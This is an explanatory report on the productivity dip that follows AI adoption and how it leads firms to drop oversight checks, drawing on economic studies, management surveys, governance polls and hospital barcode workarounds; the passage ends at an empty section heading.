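*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how complementary investment can make productivity appear to fall and then rise, even if nothing has been lost. This happens because official statistics count the cost of the investment but largely miss the asset it creates.

Suppose an insurer has 100 staff who together settle 100 units of claims a year. In the first year, ten of them stop settling claims and redesign the process around an AI system. The insurer now settles 90 units with the same 100 staff, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. But the ten have produced a better process that will last for years. If statisticians counted that process as ten units of output, measured productivity would not have fallen.

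Later, all 100 staff return to claims, and the better process lets them settle 103 units. Measured productivity is now 3% above where it started. This overstates the improvement, because the redesigned process is an asset that nobody counted as an input. If its services are worth three units a year, actual productivity hasn't changed, and any real improvement from the technology would be a gain beyond those three units.

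Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the model to the United States and found that, after adjusting for intangible investment related to computer hardware and software, total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official measure at the end of 2017. This gap in the level of productivity built up over many years and is not a difference in annual growth. In the working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004 and found a larger effect for software than for hardware. Because the statistics largely omit this investment, these estimates depend on how well the model infers its value.

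A manager usually sees the same dip in the firm's accounts, which tend to record training and process redesign as expenses. The insurer's first-year accounts would show fewer claims settled for the same wage bill, and no asset from the ten people's work.

### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, argue that AI also causes real losses while firms adjust. They used the 2021 Census survey that asked plants about barriers to adoption, and a second dataset on AI use in 2017 at about 55,000 manufacturing firms. For the plants, they combined answers about six business functions, such as quality control and maintenance, and about particular tools, such as machine vision, into one index of AI use. About 23% of plants used any AI.

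In a simple comparison, plants that used more AI produced more value. Most of that difference disappeared once McElheran and colleagues controlled for size and industry. When they also controlled for management, staff education, the age of the plant and its capital, a one-standard-deviation rise in the AI index was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. The estimate is about twice its standard error, so it is not very precise.

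A plain regression can mislead if better-run plants are more likely to adopt AI, because their other strengths would hide some of the loss. The usual remedy is an *instrument*, something that affects a plant's productivity only by changing how much AI it uses. McElheran and colleagues used whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise in answer to the question about barriers, as about 12% did. Plants whose managers did not name it had an AI index 0.083 standard deviations higher and labour productivity about 6% lower.

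If AI use is the only reason for the productivity gap, dividing the gap by 0.083 gives the effect of a full standard deviation of AI use. The same method gives a loss of about 44% for total factor productivity.

The two estimates differ so much partly because they describe different plants. The 44% applies to marginal adopters, which use AI only if they have the expertise and make up about 3% of the sample. These plants were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitalised and about half as likely to share a site with the firm's headquarters, so AI may well have disrupted them more. Errors in measuring AI use also tend to push the plain estimate towards zero.

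The instrument may also be flawed. A manager who reports a lack of AI expertise has probably thought about using AI, and plants that consider AI may already be more productive. In that case, plants that don't report the problem would look less productive for reasons unrelated to AI. The estimate divides the productivity gap by 0.083, which multiplies it by about twelve, so even a 2% gap with some other cause would produce an apparent loss of more than 20%.

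McElheran and colleagues tested for this in two groups where the expertise answer did not predict AI use: job shops, which make small batches to order, and firms with only one plant. If the instrument is sound, the answer should not predict productivity in these groups either. The differences were small, at about 2% and 1%, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. These results are reassuring, but the standard errors were about three percentage points, so the tests could not rule out a gap of 6% in either group.

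The size of the result is another reason for caution. The same method yields an estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use lowers a plant's profit by about $11 million, roughly the average plant's entire profit. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) claimed "causal evidence" of the J-curve in the abstract of its April version. The December version describes the instrument as one of several pieces of evidence and says it is not meant to give definitive causal estimates, but still states in its conclusion that AI causes losses.

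A third estimate is closer to that of the plain regression. McElheran and colleagues compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017, assuming that almost none used AI in 2012, and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use was associated with about 2% lower productivity. A loss of 1% to 2% for a typical adopter is therefore fairly plausible. Poorly prepared plants probably lost more, but the 44% estimate is too uncertain to use in a budget.

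Early adopters later grew faster. For each standard deviation of AI use in 2017, employment grew by 0.8% more over the next four years, revenue by 0.5% more and labour productivity by 0.3% more. These figures are probably too favourable because they cover only firms that survived until 2021. The gain in labour productivity is also much smaller than the earlier loss of about 2%. The two measures are not identical, but the average adopter may still have been less productive after four years than when it started. Younger firms did better, while older plants suffered most of the losses, partly because they dropped management practices that had worked.

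### What the dip means for checking

None of these studies measured what firms spent on checks, but it is reasonable to infer that the early loss of productivity makes firms less willing to pay for them. Much of the cost of checking comes around the launch, when output is lowest and the firm is also paying for training and process redesign. This creates *transition-cost pressure*, the pressure to cut other spending while a firm bears the cost of changing over.

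The previous section's example, in which checks cost $200,000 to set up and review was worth $3.40 a task, shows how long the investment can take to pay off. Suppose the insurer handles 5,000 tasks with AI in the first year, 20,000 in the second and 50,000 in the third. Review is worth only $17,000 in the first year, and the insurer doesn't recover its $200,000 until about two thirds of the way through the third. A manager who has to justify each year's budget separately will find the checks hard to defend, even though they pay for themselves.

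The benefits of oversight are also hard to see, because the losses it prevents never appear in the accounts, while the time it takes shows up as lower output. If productivity has just fallen by 10%, it is easy to blame the people reviewing the drafts for part of the fall.

This argument assumes that the firm has a limited budget. A firm that could easily borrow money and hire people would pay for the redesign and the checks at the same time, provided both were worthwhile. Money may be easier to get than skilled staff, since a large insurer can find $200,000 more readily than it can hire another claims handler with 20 years' experience.

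Checks are also likely to be worth more during the changeover, when the firm has the least money to spend on them. Staff are still learning where the system fails, so errors are probably more common and harder to spot.

### Building checks in or adding them later

Checks are probably cheaper if a firm builds them into the redesign. While a firm is still deciding who does what, adding a review step or a log only means changing a plan, but adding it later means changing a process that people have learned. Adding checks later is like attaching electric motors to a factory's old shafts instead of designing the factory around the motors.

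The AT&T history supports part of this argument. Operators monitored calls as part of their ordinary work, so when AT&T removed them it also lost a check and had to replace it. An insurer's claims handlers probably provide a similar check when they gather evidence themselves, for example by noticing that two repair invoices have the same handwriting. Firms don't budget for this kind of check, so they may not notice when it disappears. Such checks are easiest to list during the redesign, while the people who perform them are still doing the old job.

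Design also appears to affect the cost of checking. In Ahuja's tests, having a tool cite its sources and state its confidence roughly halved the output that people had to inspect. This does not show that waiting would have cost more, because a firm could add citations after launch.

The factory data are weak evidence that firms pay for protection during the dip. McElheran and colleagues found that AI use raised the stock of half-finished goods, which lets later steps continue when an earlier one fails. They also expected some plants that did not trust the AI to keep a parallel production line as a backup, a kind of safety overhead paid when a plant can least afford it. But larger stocks can also mean that work is piling up at a bottleneck, and the estimated increase relies on the same doubtful instrument as the 44% figure.

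Running the old and new processes side by side also lets a firm estimate the AI system's error rate without building much else. An insurer whose handlers still decide some claims without AI can compare their decisions with the system's. That comparison becomes far more expensive once the old process has closed. Checks can also help the firm manage the early loss of productivity, because a log of errors and corrections can show whether the redesign is working. David argues that useful statistics on the productivity of computer-based tasks will not exist until organisations measure those tasks themselves.

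Building in every check at the start can also waste money. David warns that firms adopting a new technology spend money on approaches they later abandon. A review screen designed for the first version of a claims process may be useless for the third, and a firm that waits will know more about which errors occur. No study cited here directly compares the cost of early and late checks, so it is uncertain which cost less. A test set of past claims with agreed decisions, however, remains useful if the firm changes its model, its software or the order of its work. If the budget covers only part of the checking at launch, the test set is a better first purchase than an elaborate review screen, because the insurer can use it to compare each new version of the process with the last.

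## Management practices that help a firm adopt AI and watch it

A test set or a log is useful only if somebody regularly looks at the results and acts on them. Economists have spent about two decades measuring how firms differ in such habits, which they call *structured management practices*, meaning the regular use of targets, performance indicators, reviews and incentives. If these practices also make a firm more likely to adopt AI, the early adopters may be unusually well equipped to monitor it. Some evidence from British firms supports this, but evidence from American factories suggests that adopting AI can weaken these practices.

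### How surveys score management

*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) uses management scores from telephone interviews with managers at about 4,000 firms in Europe, the United States and Asia. A team of 51 interviewers conducted the interviews in the summer of 2006 and scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 questions. They asked open questions, such as how the firm promotes its employees, and kept asking for examples until they could judge what the firm usually did. The managers did not know about the scoring, so they had less reason to make the firm sound better than it was.

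Statistical offices use questionnaires with fixed answers, which reach more firms, but managers can often guess which answers look good. The ONS's Management and Expectations Survey averages the answers to 16 questions into a score between 0 and 1. The questions cover how the firm responds to problems, its performance indicators, its targets, and how it promotes, trains and deals with staff.

According to the World Management Survey's *Original Papers*, a collection of research from the survey's interviews, firms with higher management scores tend to be more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. There is also a long tail of very badly managed firms.

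### Better returns from computers

After 1995, productivity accelerated in the United States but not in Europe, although European firms could buy the same computers at similar prices. The American acceleration was especially strong in industries that used a lot of information technology (IT), such as retail and wholesale. Bloom and colleagues wanted to know whether American management was the reason. Since the United States differs from Europe in many other ways, they compared more than 11,000 workplaces within Britain, using data from 1995 to 2003. Some workplaces belonged to American multinationals, some to other multinationals and some to British firms.

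With other inputs held constant, each extra 1% of IT capital was associated with 0.063% more output per worker at American-owned workplaces and 0.046% more at those owned by other multinationals. Bloom and colleagues describe this as 6.3% and 4.6% for a doubling of IT capital, but the figures work out to about 4.5% and 3.3%. The American advantage was concentrated in industries that used IT heavily.

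Workplaces bought by American companies got more from IT than other takeover targets did, but only from the second year after the takeover, which fits the idea that reorganisation takes time. Before the takeover, they got no more from IT than the other targets, which suggests that American companies weren't simply buying workplaces that were already good with computers. However, the comparison before takeovers used only 261 observations, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

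Bloom and colleagues then used the interview scores of 720 firms in seven European countries, concentrating on four questions about how a firm hires, rewards and promotes staff and deals with poor performers. Firms that scored higher on these questions got more from IT. When the researchers accounted for this, the American advantage fell by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

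Scores for targets and monitoring showed no such reliable link, which matters for AI because those practices look most like oversight. A weakness of the study is that it assumes management practices hardly changed between 1999, when the company accounts begin, and 2006, when the only interviews took place.

### Which British firms adopted AI

Coyle and colleagues studied which firms adopt AI, not which firms profit from it. They took firms' management scores from the 2020 ONS survey and AI use from the 2023 survey. Half of the firms that answered the technology questions said AI was not applicable to their business. In their main analysis, they excluded these firms and compared AI users with firms that considered AI applicable but had neither tested nor used it. This left 1,292 firms, about a third of which used AI.

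Among firms of similar size, industry, age, region and productivity, those with a management score 0.1 higher in 2020 were about 2.6 percentage points more likely to use AI in 2023. This association is modest. AI users had an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.59 for non-users, and the whole statistical model explains only about 2% of the variation in adoption.

The table shows the results for each part of the score.

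| Part of the score | What it covers | Average score | Extra chance of using AI for each 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous improvement | whether the firm only reacts to problems or also works to prevent them | 0.87 | 1.0 points (could be chance) |
| Performance indicators | how many the firm tracks, and how often managers and staff review them | 0.49 | 2.2 points (borderline) |
| Targets | how the firm sets them, explains them and links them to rewards | 0.55 | 1.7 points (clear) |
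| Employment practices | promotion, training and handling of poor performance | 0.67 | 0.8 points (could be chance) |

Performance monitoring, meaning the use of indicators and targets, therefore predicts AI adoption best. Firms that track many indicators may just have more data, so Coyle and colleagues controlled for how many kinds of data analysis each firm used. They conclude that their results hold, but only the result for targets clearly does. The estimate for indicators fell from 2.2 points to 1.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

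The overall score did not predict the use of robotics, specialised software or specialised equipment, and it predicted cloud computing less than half as strongly as AI. Coyle and colleagues argue that if the score merely identified good firms, it should have predicted all of these technologies. The test is sensible, but specialised software is a poor comparison because more than 90% of the firms in that analysis already used it, which left little variation to predict.

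The finding that the link with management is unique to AI also depends on leaving out firms that called a technology "not applicable". If those firms count as non-users, the management score predicts adoption of all five technologies. Robotics is the fairest comparison because it was about as rare as AI, and with those firms counted, its link with management is about a third as strong as AI's. AI adoption seems to depend more on management than robotics adoption does, but calling the link unique to AI is too strong. Some badly run firms may have said that AI did not apply to them because nobody there had looked into it.

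Coyle and colleagues also matched firms that had above-median management scores with similar firms that had lower scores. About 28% of the lower-scoring firms used AI, and across four versions of the matching, the rate was 5 to 10 percentage points higher among the higher-scoring firms. Size, age, industry, region and productivity are unlikely to explain this gap, because the matched firms were alike in those respects.

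Matching cannot rule out causes that Coyle and colleagues did not match on. For example, a chief executive who likes new methods might both introduce performance indicators and buy AI. The AI users also spent about four times as much on software in 2021 as the non-users. The link between management and AI use held after controlling for such spending, though in a much smaller sample. A firm's AI use in 2023 cannot have raised its management score in 2020, but the survey asked only about use in 2023, so some firms may have started using AI before the first survey.

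### What a well-run firm already has

The hopeful inference from these results is that a firm that tracks indicators and acts on them already has much of what AI monitoring needs. Suppose an insurer counts complaints every week, discusses the figure in a team meeting, and changes its procedures when the figure passes a limit. To monitor a claims model, it could add the share of drafts that handlers overrule, discuss that in the same meeting, and name the person who switches the model off if the share gets too high. An insurer without these habits could buy the same monitoring software, but it would also have to start holding the meeting. (The ONS survey excludes financial services, so insurers are not in the data.)

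*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes an empirical study identifying ten kinds of organisational practice that should accompany AI. Management has to keep adjusting how the firm uses a system as conditions change, for example by testing a change before making it permanent. A firm that regularly reviews its work would find this easier.

British firms scored highest, at 0.87, on responding to problems and lowest, at 0.49, on tracking and reviewing indicators. If their answers are accurate, many firms are good at fixing problems they know about but weaker at keeping the figures that would reveal others. This weakness is serious with AI because a wrong answer from a language model often looks just like a right one.

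The survey also recorded firms that had tested AI without using it, which gives a rough measure of evaluation. Among 849 firms that had either used AI or only tested it, the management score did not predict which firms had used it. Well-managed firms were more likely to try AI, but there is no sign that they were more selective afterward. Some of the tests were still under way, however, so the comparison is weak evidence about firms that tested AI and rejected it.

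Well-managed firms may also be adopting AI to monitor their staff. Coyle and colleagues point out that firms that already watch their staff closely may want AI in order to watch them more. Software for this is common. In an employer survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, 90% of US managers said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across four European countries was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%. A tool that records how many claims a handler approves per hour monitors the handler, but it would not show errors in the AI's drafts, and it might encourage the handler to approve them faster.

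Among firms with several sites, those that decided on new products only at headquarters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those that let individual sites decide. Coyle and colleagues tentatively suggest that teams close to the work are better at finding uses for AI. But a headquarters that leaves such decisions to its sites may not know which systems they are running. Coyle and colleagues warn that without structured monitoring, local freedom can lead to fragmented experiments.

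### How older factories lost these practices

McElheran and colleagues, whose study of American factories found early productivity losses from AI, also report that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use reduced the structured management score by 0.83 standard deviations at plants at least 25 years old. These are ordinary factories, since the average plant in the data was about 29 years old.

The 0.83 figure is the difference between the effects at older and younger plants. Younger plants gained an estimated 0.12, which could easily be chance, so the implied fall at older plants is about 0.71.

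McElheran and colleagues trace the loss mainly to two practices: reviews of performance indicators by non-managers, and employees' awareness of production targets. Both help a factory use what its frontline workers notice. They cite a study of a car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used these notes to improve the process for everyone doing similar work.

The detailed estimates complicate this account, because much of the gap between older and younger plants in frontline reviews and awareness of targets comes from younger plants strengthening these practices as they adopted AI. The estimates for younger plants are positive for both practices and about twice their standard errors. Adding the extra effect at older plants to these estimates gives a small loss of frontline reviews at older plants and almost no change in awareness of targets.

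McElheran and colleagues also calculated how much the lost practices had reduced productivity. They multiplied the 0.83 fall by the effect of management on productivity in an experiment at Indian factories, which gave a loss of 32%. The total loss at older plants was 68%, so they conclude that the lost practices explain roughly half of it.

That share is probably too high, because successive losses compound. If worse management cut productivity to 68% of its original level, other causes must have cut the remainder by 53% to reach 32%. Calculated this way, the lost practices account for about a third of the fall. The estimate also relies on the big assumption that management matters as much in an American factory as in an Indian one, although a second calculation with American data gave a similar loss of 29%.

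The 0.83 figure has the same weakness as the study's 44% productivity estimate because both use the manager's answer about AI expertise as an instrument. At older plants, that answer shifted AI use by only 0.068 standard deviations, so the method multiplies any gap between the two groups of plants by about 15. A fall of 0.71 could therefore come from a gap of about 0.05 standard deviations in their management scores.

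Careless form-filling could produce a gap that small. The plant manager usually answered both the question about expertise and the questions about management. A manager in a hurry might not tick lack of AI expertise as a barrier, and might also leave several management practices unticked. The plant would then appear to have AI expertise and poor management, regardless of its actual expertise or practices. The direction of the finding is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

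### How both findings can be true

The British study measured management before firms adopted AI, and the American one estimated AI's later effect on management, so a firm could need good routines to adopt AI and then let them lapse. The two studies' findings about which firms adopt AI are also broadly consistent. In a simple comparison of the American plants, those that focused more on indicators and targets used more AI.

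The British data give rough evidence that the routines have not lapsed. Firms' 2023 management scores predict AI use about as well as their 2020 scores do, with each 0.1 of score associated with AI use around 2.8 percentage points higher. If AI had worn down management at the firms that adopted it, the 2023 scores should predict AI use less well. Coyle and colleagues suggest that adopting AI may have improved some practices. But many of these firms had probably been using AI for only a year or so, which may be too soon for routines to lapse.

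The type of AI probably matters too. The American data cover factory AI, which can replace the work that a review meeting was about. The British survey also counted chatbots, and a firm whose marketing team starts using one has little reason to cancel the factory's morning meeting.

The firms also differ. Like the 44% figure, the American estimate applies only to marginal adopters, which were poorly prepared for AI. A well-run firm that adopts AI because it has found a good use for it may lose much less. Age alone cannot explain the difference, since about two thirds of the British firms were more than 20 years old.

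If the American finding is even partly right, a firm's management score when it adopts AI does not reliably predict how well it will watch the system two years later. Suppose a factory installs cameras that detect scratched parts. The daily meeting about defects may seem redundant because the system already counts them. But a worker at that meeting might have mentioned that the cameras miss scratches on dark parts. A manager who cancels the meeting saves time every day but loses a check on the cameras, and AT&T lost a similar check when it removed its operators.

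### What the surveys don't measure

Management surveys measure how firms monitor their production, staff and targets, not how they monitor AI systems. A factory that tracks ten indicators of output and none of its AI system's errors could get a high score. Some practices that raise a firm's score, such as linking rewards to targets, could make checking worse. If an insurer rewards its claims handlers for the number of claims they close, handlers who read each AI draft carefully earn less.

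People management may matter more for oversight than the British results suggest. Good review depends on having capable reviewers, moving them into the role and dealing with those who approve everything. These practices resemble the ones Bloom and colleagues linked to better returns from IT, although Coyle and colleagues found no clear link between employment practices and AI adoption. A firm could be good at choosing and introducing AI but poor at staffing the review.

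No study appears to link management scores directly to AI oversight. The nearest evidence is a survey in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), in which managers at 1,359 firms rated, from 1 to 5, how important it would be for a person to critically review AI results on particular tasks. These ratings measure opinion, and a manager can rate review as very important without paying anyone to do it.

The ONS could fill much of this gap by adding a few questions to a later wave of its survey. It could ask whether a firm tested its main AI system on its own data before using it, which indicator of the system's errors it tracks, and when it last changed or stopped the system because of that indicator. Because the ONS surveys many of the same firms repeatedly, it could then see whether well-managed firms check their AI systems more, and whether they still do so three years later.

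## How checks are dropped during a rollout

A firm can lose most of its checks without deciding to or changing its policy. A manager waives one test because the launch date is close, a team starts using an unapproved tool, and a year later reviewers are hardly reading the drafts. These lapses have different causes, but many follow a pattern that researchers found in factories long before language models, in which skipping a check brings an immediate benefit and the harm comes much later.

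### The capability trap

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) tried to explain why so many firms fail to benefit from well-known methods of improving their work. They did more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, semiconductors and oil, and built simulation models of what they saw. They call the pattern they found the *capability trap*.

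In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much usable output each hour yields. Maintenance, training and problem-solving add to capability, which declines without them. If output falls short of the target and staff are already working all the overtime they can, they can still find time by skipping maintenance. Output then rises, because people spend more hours on production and capability has not yet declined. Repenning and Sterman call this interval a "grace period". Later the machines wear and defects multiply, so output falls short by more than before and staff skip more maintenance.

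The same can happen at the insurer. Suppose its claims team has 400 working hours a week and spends 40 of them maintaining the AI system by reading the log, rerunning the tests and correcting the model's instructions. A good draft takes a handler 12 minutes, and a faulty one takes an extra hour to fix. If 5% of drafts are faulty, the average claim takes 15 minutes, and the team settles 1,440 claims a week in its remaining 360 hours.

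The team then stops the upkeep so it can clear a backlog. The results below assume that the share of faulty drafts rises by half a percentage point each week from then on.

| Week without upkeep | Faulty drafts | Claims settled that week | Running total, compared with keeping the upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,600 | 160 more |
| 7 | 8% | 1,429 | 501 more |
| 13 | 11% | 1,290 | 65 fewer |
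| 26 | 17.5% | 1,067 | 3,668 fewer |

Over the first 13 weeks, the team settles only 65 fewer claims than it would have without the cut, out of more than 18,000. A manager who looks at quarterly totals would see no harm, although weekly output has by then fallen 10%. Restoring the upkeep at that point would at first reduce output further, to about 1,160 claims a week, which makes the trap hard to leave.

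The figures are invented and assume that handlers catch every faulty draft. If handlers miss some, output falls more slowly, and the first sign of trouble may be a customer complaint months later.

Managers in the trap also tend to misjudge why output rises and falls. Repenning and Sterman describe a manager who needs six more hours of productive work a week from each person and pressures staff to provide them. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and four by quietly dropping training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and credits all of it to harder work, which overstates the effect threefold. When output falls later, the manager concludes that staff are slacking again. A firm in the early dip of the productivity J-curve, when output is low anyway, is particularly likely to make this mistake.

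The case studies make the trap plausible but do not show how common it is. Repenning and Sterman report seeing these dynamics in almost every organisation they studied, which may mean that the trap is widespread or that the model is easy to fit to any struggling firm. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) examines one firm's attempt to improve two of its core processes. *The Capability Trap* applies the theory to the fatal collapse of a bridge in Minneapolis and to US health care. These studies explain failures after the event.

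The theory also fits some AI checks better than others. Tests, logs and staff training resemble maintenance because they keep the whole system working well. Reviewing a draft helps only that draft, unless somebody records the error and fixes its cause. If a firm stops reviewing drafts, errors reach customers from the first day, and the only grace period is the time before someone complains.

### Waiving checks to meet a deadline

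The accounting and consulting firm EY published its AI Risk and Governance Survey in September 2026, in *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026). *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), a commentary by a governance adviser, reports that it covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies valued at more than $1 billion. Some 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% said it had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline, a figure also given in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026). EY (2026) concluded that companies' processes and controls are not keeping pace with their use of AI.

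With 202 respondents, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 40% and 54%. The question also counts companies rather than launches, so a company that waived one check in fifty projects counts the same as one that waives every check. "Bypassed" could mean skipping a form or skipping the only test. However, senior people probably don't hear about every shortcut, so the figure may be too low.

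Neely also reports that 92% of companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. If the reviewed systems were typical, many of the waived checks would have found problems too. But companies may well send their riskiest systems for review, and a "problem" could be as minor as a missing document.

EY has an interest in these results. Its *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises services for strengthening accountability and control over AI. Most sponsors of similar surveys have the same kind of interest. Grant Thornton sells advice, the professional association ISACA sells training and credentials, and OneTrust sells governance software. These sponsors have reason to ask questions that make governance look inadequate. The answers aren't necessarily false, but any bias probably makes governance look worse than it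 is.

Other surveys also find that firms feel pressure to move quickly. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports a Grant Thornton survey of 950 senior business leaders, in which 75% said their boards had approved major AI investments and 48% said their boards had not set expectations for governing AI. If both figures cover all the respondents, at least 23% had boards that approved major investments without setting expectations.

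Survey estimates of how much firms value speed depend on how the question is worded. In February 2026, EY (2026) polled 500 leaders at technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Of these, 85% put speed to market first and managed risks as they arose, while 15% put "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment" first. Few managers would choose vetting described as "exhaustive," so the question probably exaggerates the preference for speed.

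Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies by the research firm Vanson Bourne. Of these, 45% placed governance and access controls among their highest priorities, while only 26% did so for deploying AI as quickly as possible. In a December survey by EY (2026), senior leaders said they were willing to accept higher overhead and slower rollouts to protect data and govern autonomous systems.

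These answers can all be sincere. A chief executive can prefer caution in general while a project leader has a launch on Monday and a test that would take until Thursday. That makes the 47% figure useful, because it measures what happened rather than what people prefer.

It therefore matters who can stop a launch. In EY's February poll, 50% of technology executives said that their AI governance or ethics leaders could halt an important project on their own authority. Another 42% said that halting one required the board or the chief executive. In those companies, a governance leader who finds a fault two days before launch has to persuade someone who probably wants the launch, and it goes ahead unless they succeed in time.

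Checks take time, which creates pressure to waive them. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports a OneTrust survey in which 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. The figure is weak evidence on whether the delays were worthwhile, because a review that stopped a dangerous launch would also count as slowing a project.

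### Rules that exist only on paper

When 98% of large companies have a policy, having one is little evidence of how well a company checks its systems. Geller (2026), in *Companies’ AI strategies don’t account for their agentic tools*, quotes EY's warning that "Formal governance and operational effectiveness are not the same thing." According to Neely, 91% of the companies in EY's September survey were piloting or deploying AI agents, and roughly half of those had not updated their governance for the risks of agents. A policy written for chatbots might require a person to read every answer before using it, but it is unclear how that rule would apply to an agent that takes forty steps before it produces an answer.

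Some rules go unused because people don't know how to apply them. *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* from Zapier, which sells automation software, found that 75% of practitioners said their organisation had clearly documented its expectations, and 69% said those expectations were hard to turn into decisions about a particular system. At least 44% therefore said both.

Senior managers may be no better at choosing controls. In a survey by EY (2025), executives had to pick the right controls for five AI-related risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY decided which answers were right, so the low scores may partly reflect disagreement about what a good control is.

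Other rules describe something the firm has never tried. ISACA asked 681 European professionals, in roles such as IT audit and security, how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. Of these, 59% did not know, and 21% said within half an hour. Respondents who did not know may have colleagues who could halt the system quickly, so the survey does not establish ISACA's inference that in most organisations a faulty system could run for more than half an hour. But a firm that had practised switching its system off would probably have more staff who knew how long it takes.

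The gap can be widest where AI systems have the most power. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders. Of these, 41% said agents in their organisation could make or approve material business decisions, and 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect failures and recover from them. So at least 35% had given agents this power without such controls.

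Repenning and Sterman describe a firm that spent millions on a new product development process, with formal reviews at each stage and compulsory project-management software. The firm also started many new projects because it expected the process to make engineers faster. Engineers had to learn the new tools while doing their usual work to the old deadlines, and they cut corners while appearing to follow the process. Managers blamed a lack of discipline, and another firm with the same difficulty appointed "compliance managers" to enforce its rules. The engineers said nobody had given them the time to follow the process.

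Neely suggests that a firm ask when an assurance review last changed a deployment decision. If none ever has, the firm's systems may all have been excellent, but the reviews are more likely a formality.

### Working around a control

Staff can also bypass a control that the firm has paid for and switched on. One of the best-documented examples comes from hospitals that introduced bar codes for medicines.

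In a barcode medication administration system, a nurse uses a handheld scanner to read the bar codes on the patient's wristband and the medicine. The software compares them with the patient's electronic record to confirm the right patient, medicine, dose, route and time. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses used these systems in practice. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, took part in one hospital's analysis of how its process could fail, and examined logs of alerts that nurses had overridden.

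Today's Hospitalist's *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety* reports that, across five hospitals and nearly 308,000 doses, nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medicines. Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. For example, some nurses attached copies of patients' bar codes to the computer cart, or scanned several patients' medicines in advance and carried them round together.

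Most of the causes lay in the design of the process. Some medicines arrived with no bar code, some with several, and some with a label covering the bar code the nurse needed to scan. A nurse giving a drug through a drip might have to wake a sleeping patient to scan the wristband. Koppel and colleagues recommend that hospitals redesign their procedures so that following them is easier than avoiding them.

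If a medicine has no bar code, overriding the alert may be the only way to give it on time, so not every override is a mistake. The log also misses some of the worst workarounds. If a nurse scans a copy of the wristband in the corridor, the log records a check that never happened. The 10.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the system failed to protect a patient. Koppel and colleagues listed the possible consequences of each workaround but did not count injuries. A later study, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, avoided the problem with the logs by using disguised observers in four Dutch hospitals.

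The habit has continued with newer equipment. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a more recent study of nurses using electronic medication records, found that some left the computer in the corridor and memorised what to give. The nurses' shortcuts were combinations of a few standard ones, though they looked varied at first.

A review screen for AI drafts can encourage the same behaviour. Suppose the insurer's software won't let handlers approve a draft until they have opened every evidence file. If each file takes 40 seconds to load, handlers will learn to open a dozen claims at once and leave while they load. The log will show that they opened every file, whether or not they read it. The insurer could punish them, but making the files load faster would probably improve review more.

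### Tools that nobody approved

Staff can avoid a control by using a different tool. In EY's February 2026 poll of technology companies, executives said that 52% of department-level AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight. That figure is necessarily a guess, since a company has no register of the projects it doesn't know about. The executives' answers about data leaks may be more reliable, and 45% reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the previous year because employees had used unauthorised AI tools.

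Outside the technology industry, the figures are lower but still large. Pogorelec reports that 31% of the decision-makers in the Vanson Bourne survey knew of unapproved tools in use, and 32% believed staff were using AI in ways their compliance team would reject. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications, and said that "blocking access doesn't work".

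The problem gets harder when employees can build agents as well as use chatbots. In EY's 2025 survey, two-thirds of companies allowed employees to develop or deploy their own agents in some form, but only 60% of those had formal policies for it across the organisation. About a quarter of all the companies surveyed therefore allowed this without such a policy. Neely reports that in the September 2026 survey, 26% said they could not detect unauthorised agents in their systems.

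A ban is easy to announce, but it can leave a firm knowing less than before, because people who break a rule have a reason to hide it. Repenning and Sterman found that engineers under pressure routinely concealed serious design problems. Engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". Firms may also miss AI use when they don't ask about it, and a third of respondents to the ISACA survey said their organisation didn't require staff to disclose when they had used AI in their work.

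In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% said that AI projects needed faster authorisation, and 91% of those also said that the control of AI needed to be more effective. These two wishes may well be compatible, although Pogorelec presents them as a tension. If approval takes six weeks and a free chatbot takes a minute, many people will use the chatbot. An insurer that approves low-risk uses within a day and fully evaluates only the systems that decide claims would test each tool less thoroughly on average, but it might still check more of its AI use in some way.

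### Review that becomes perfunctory

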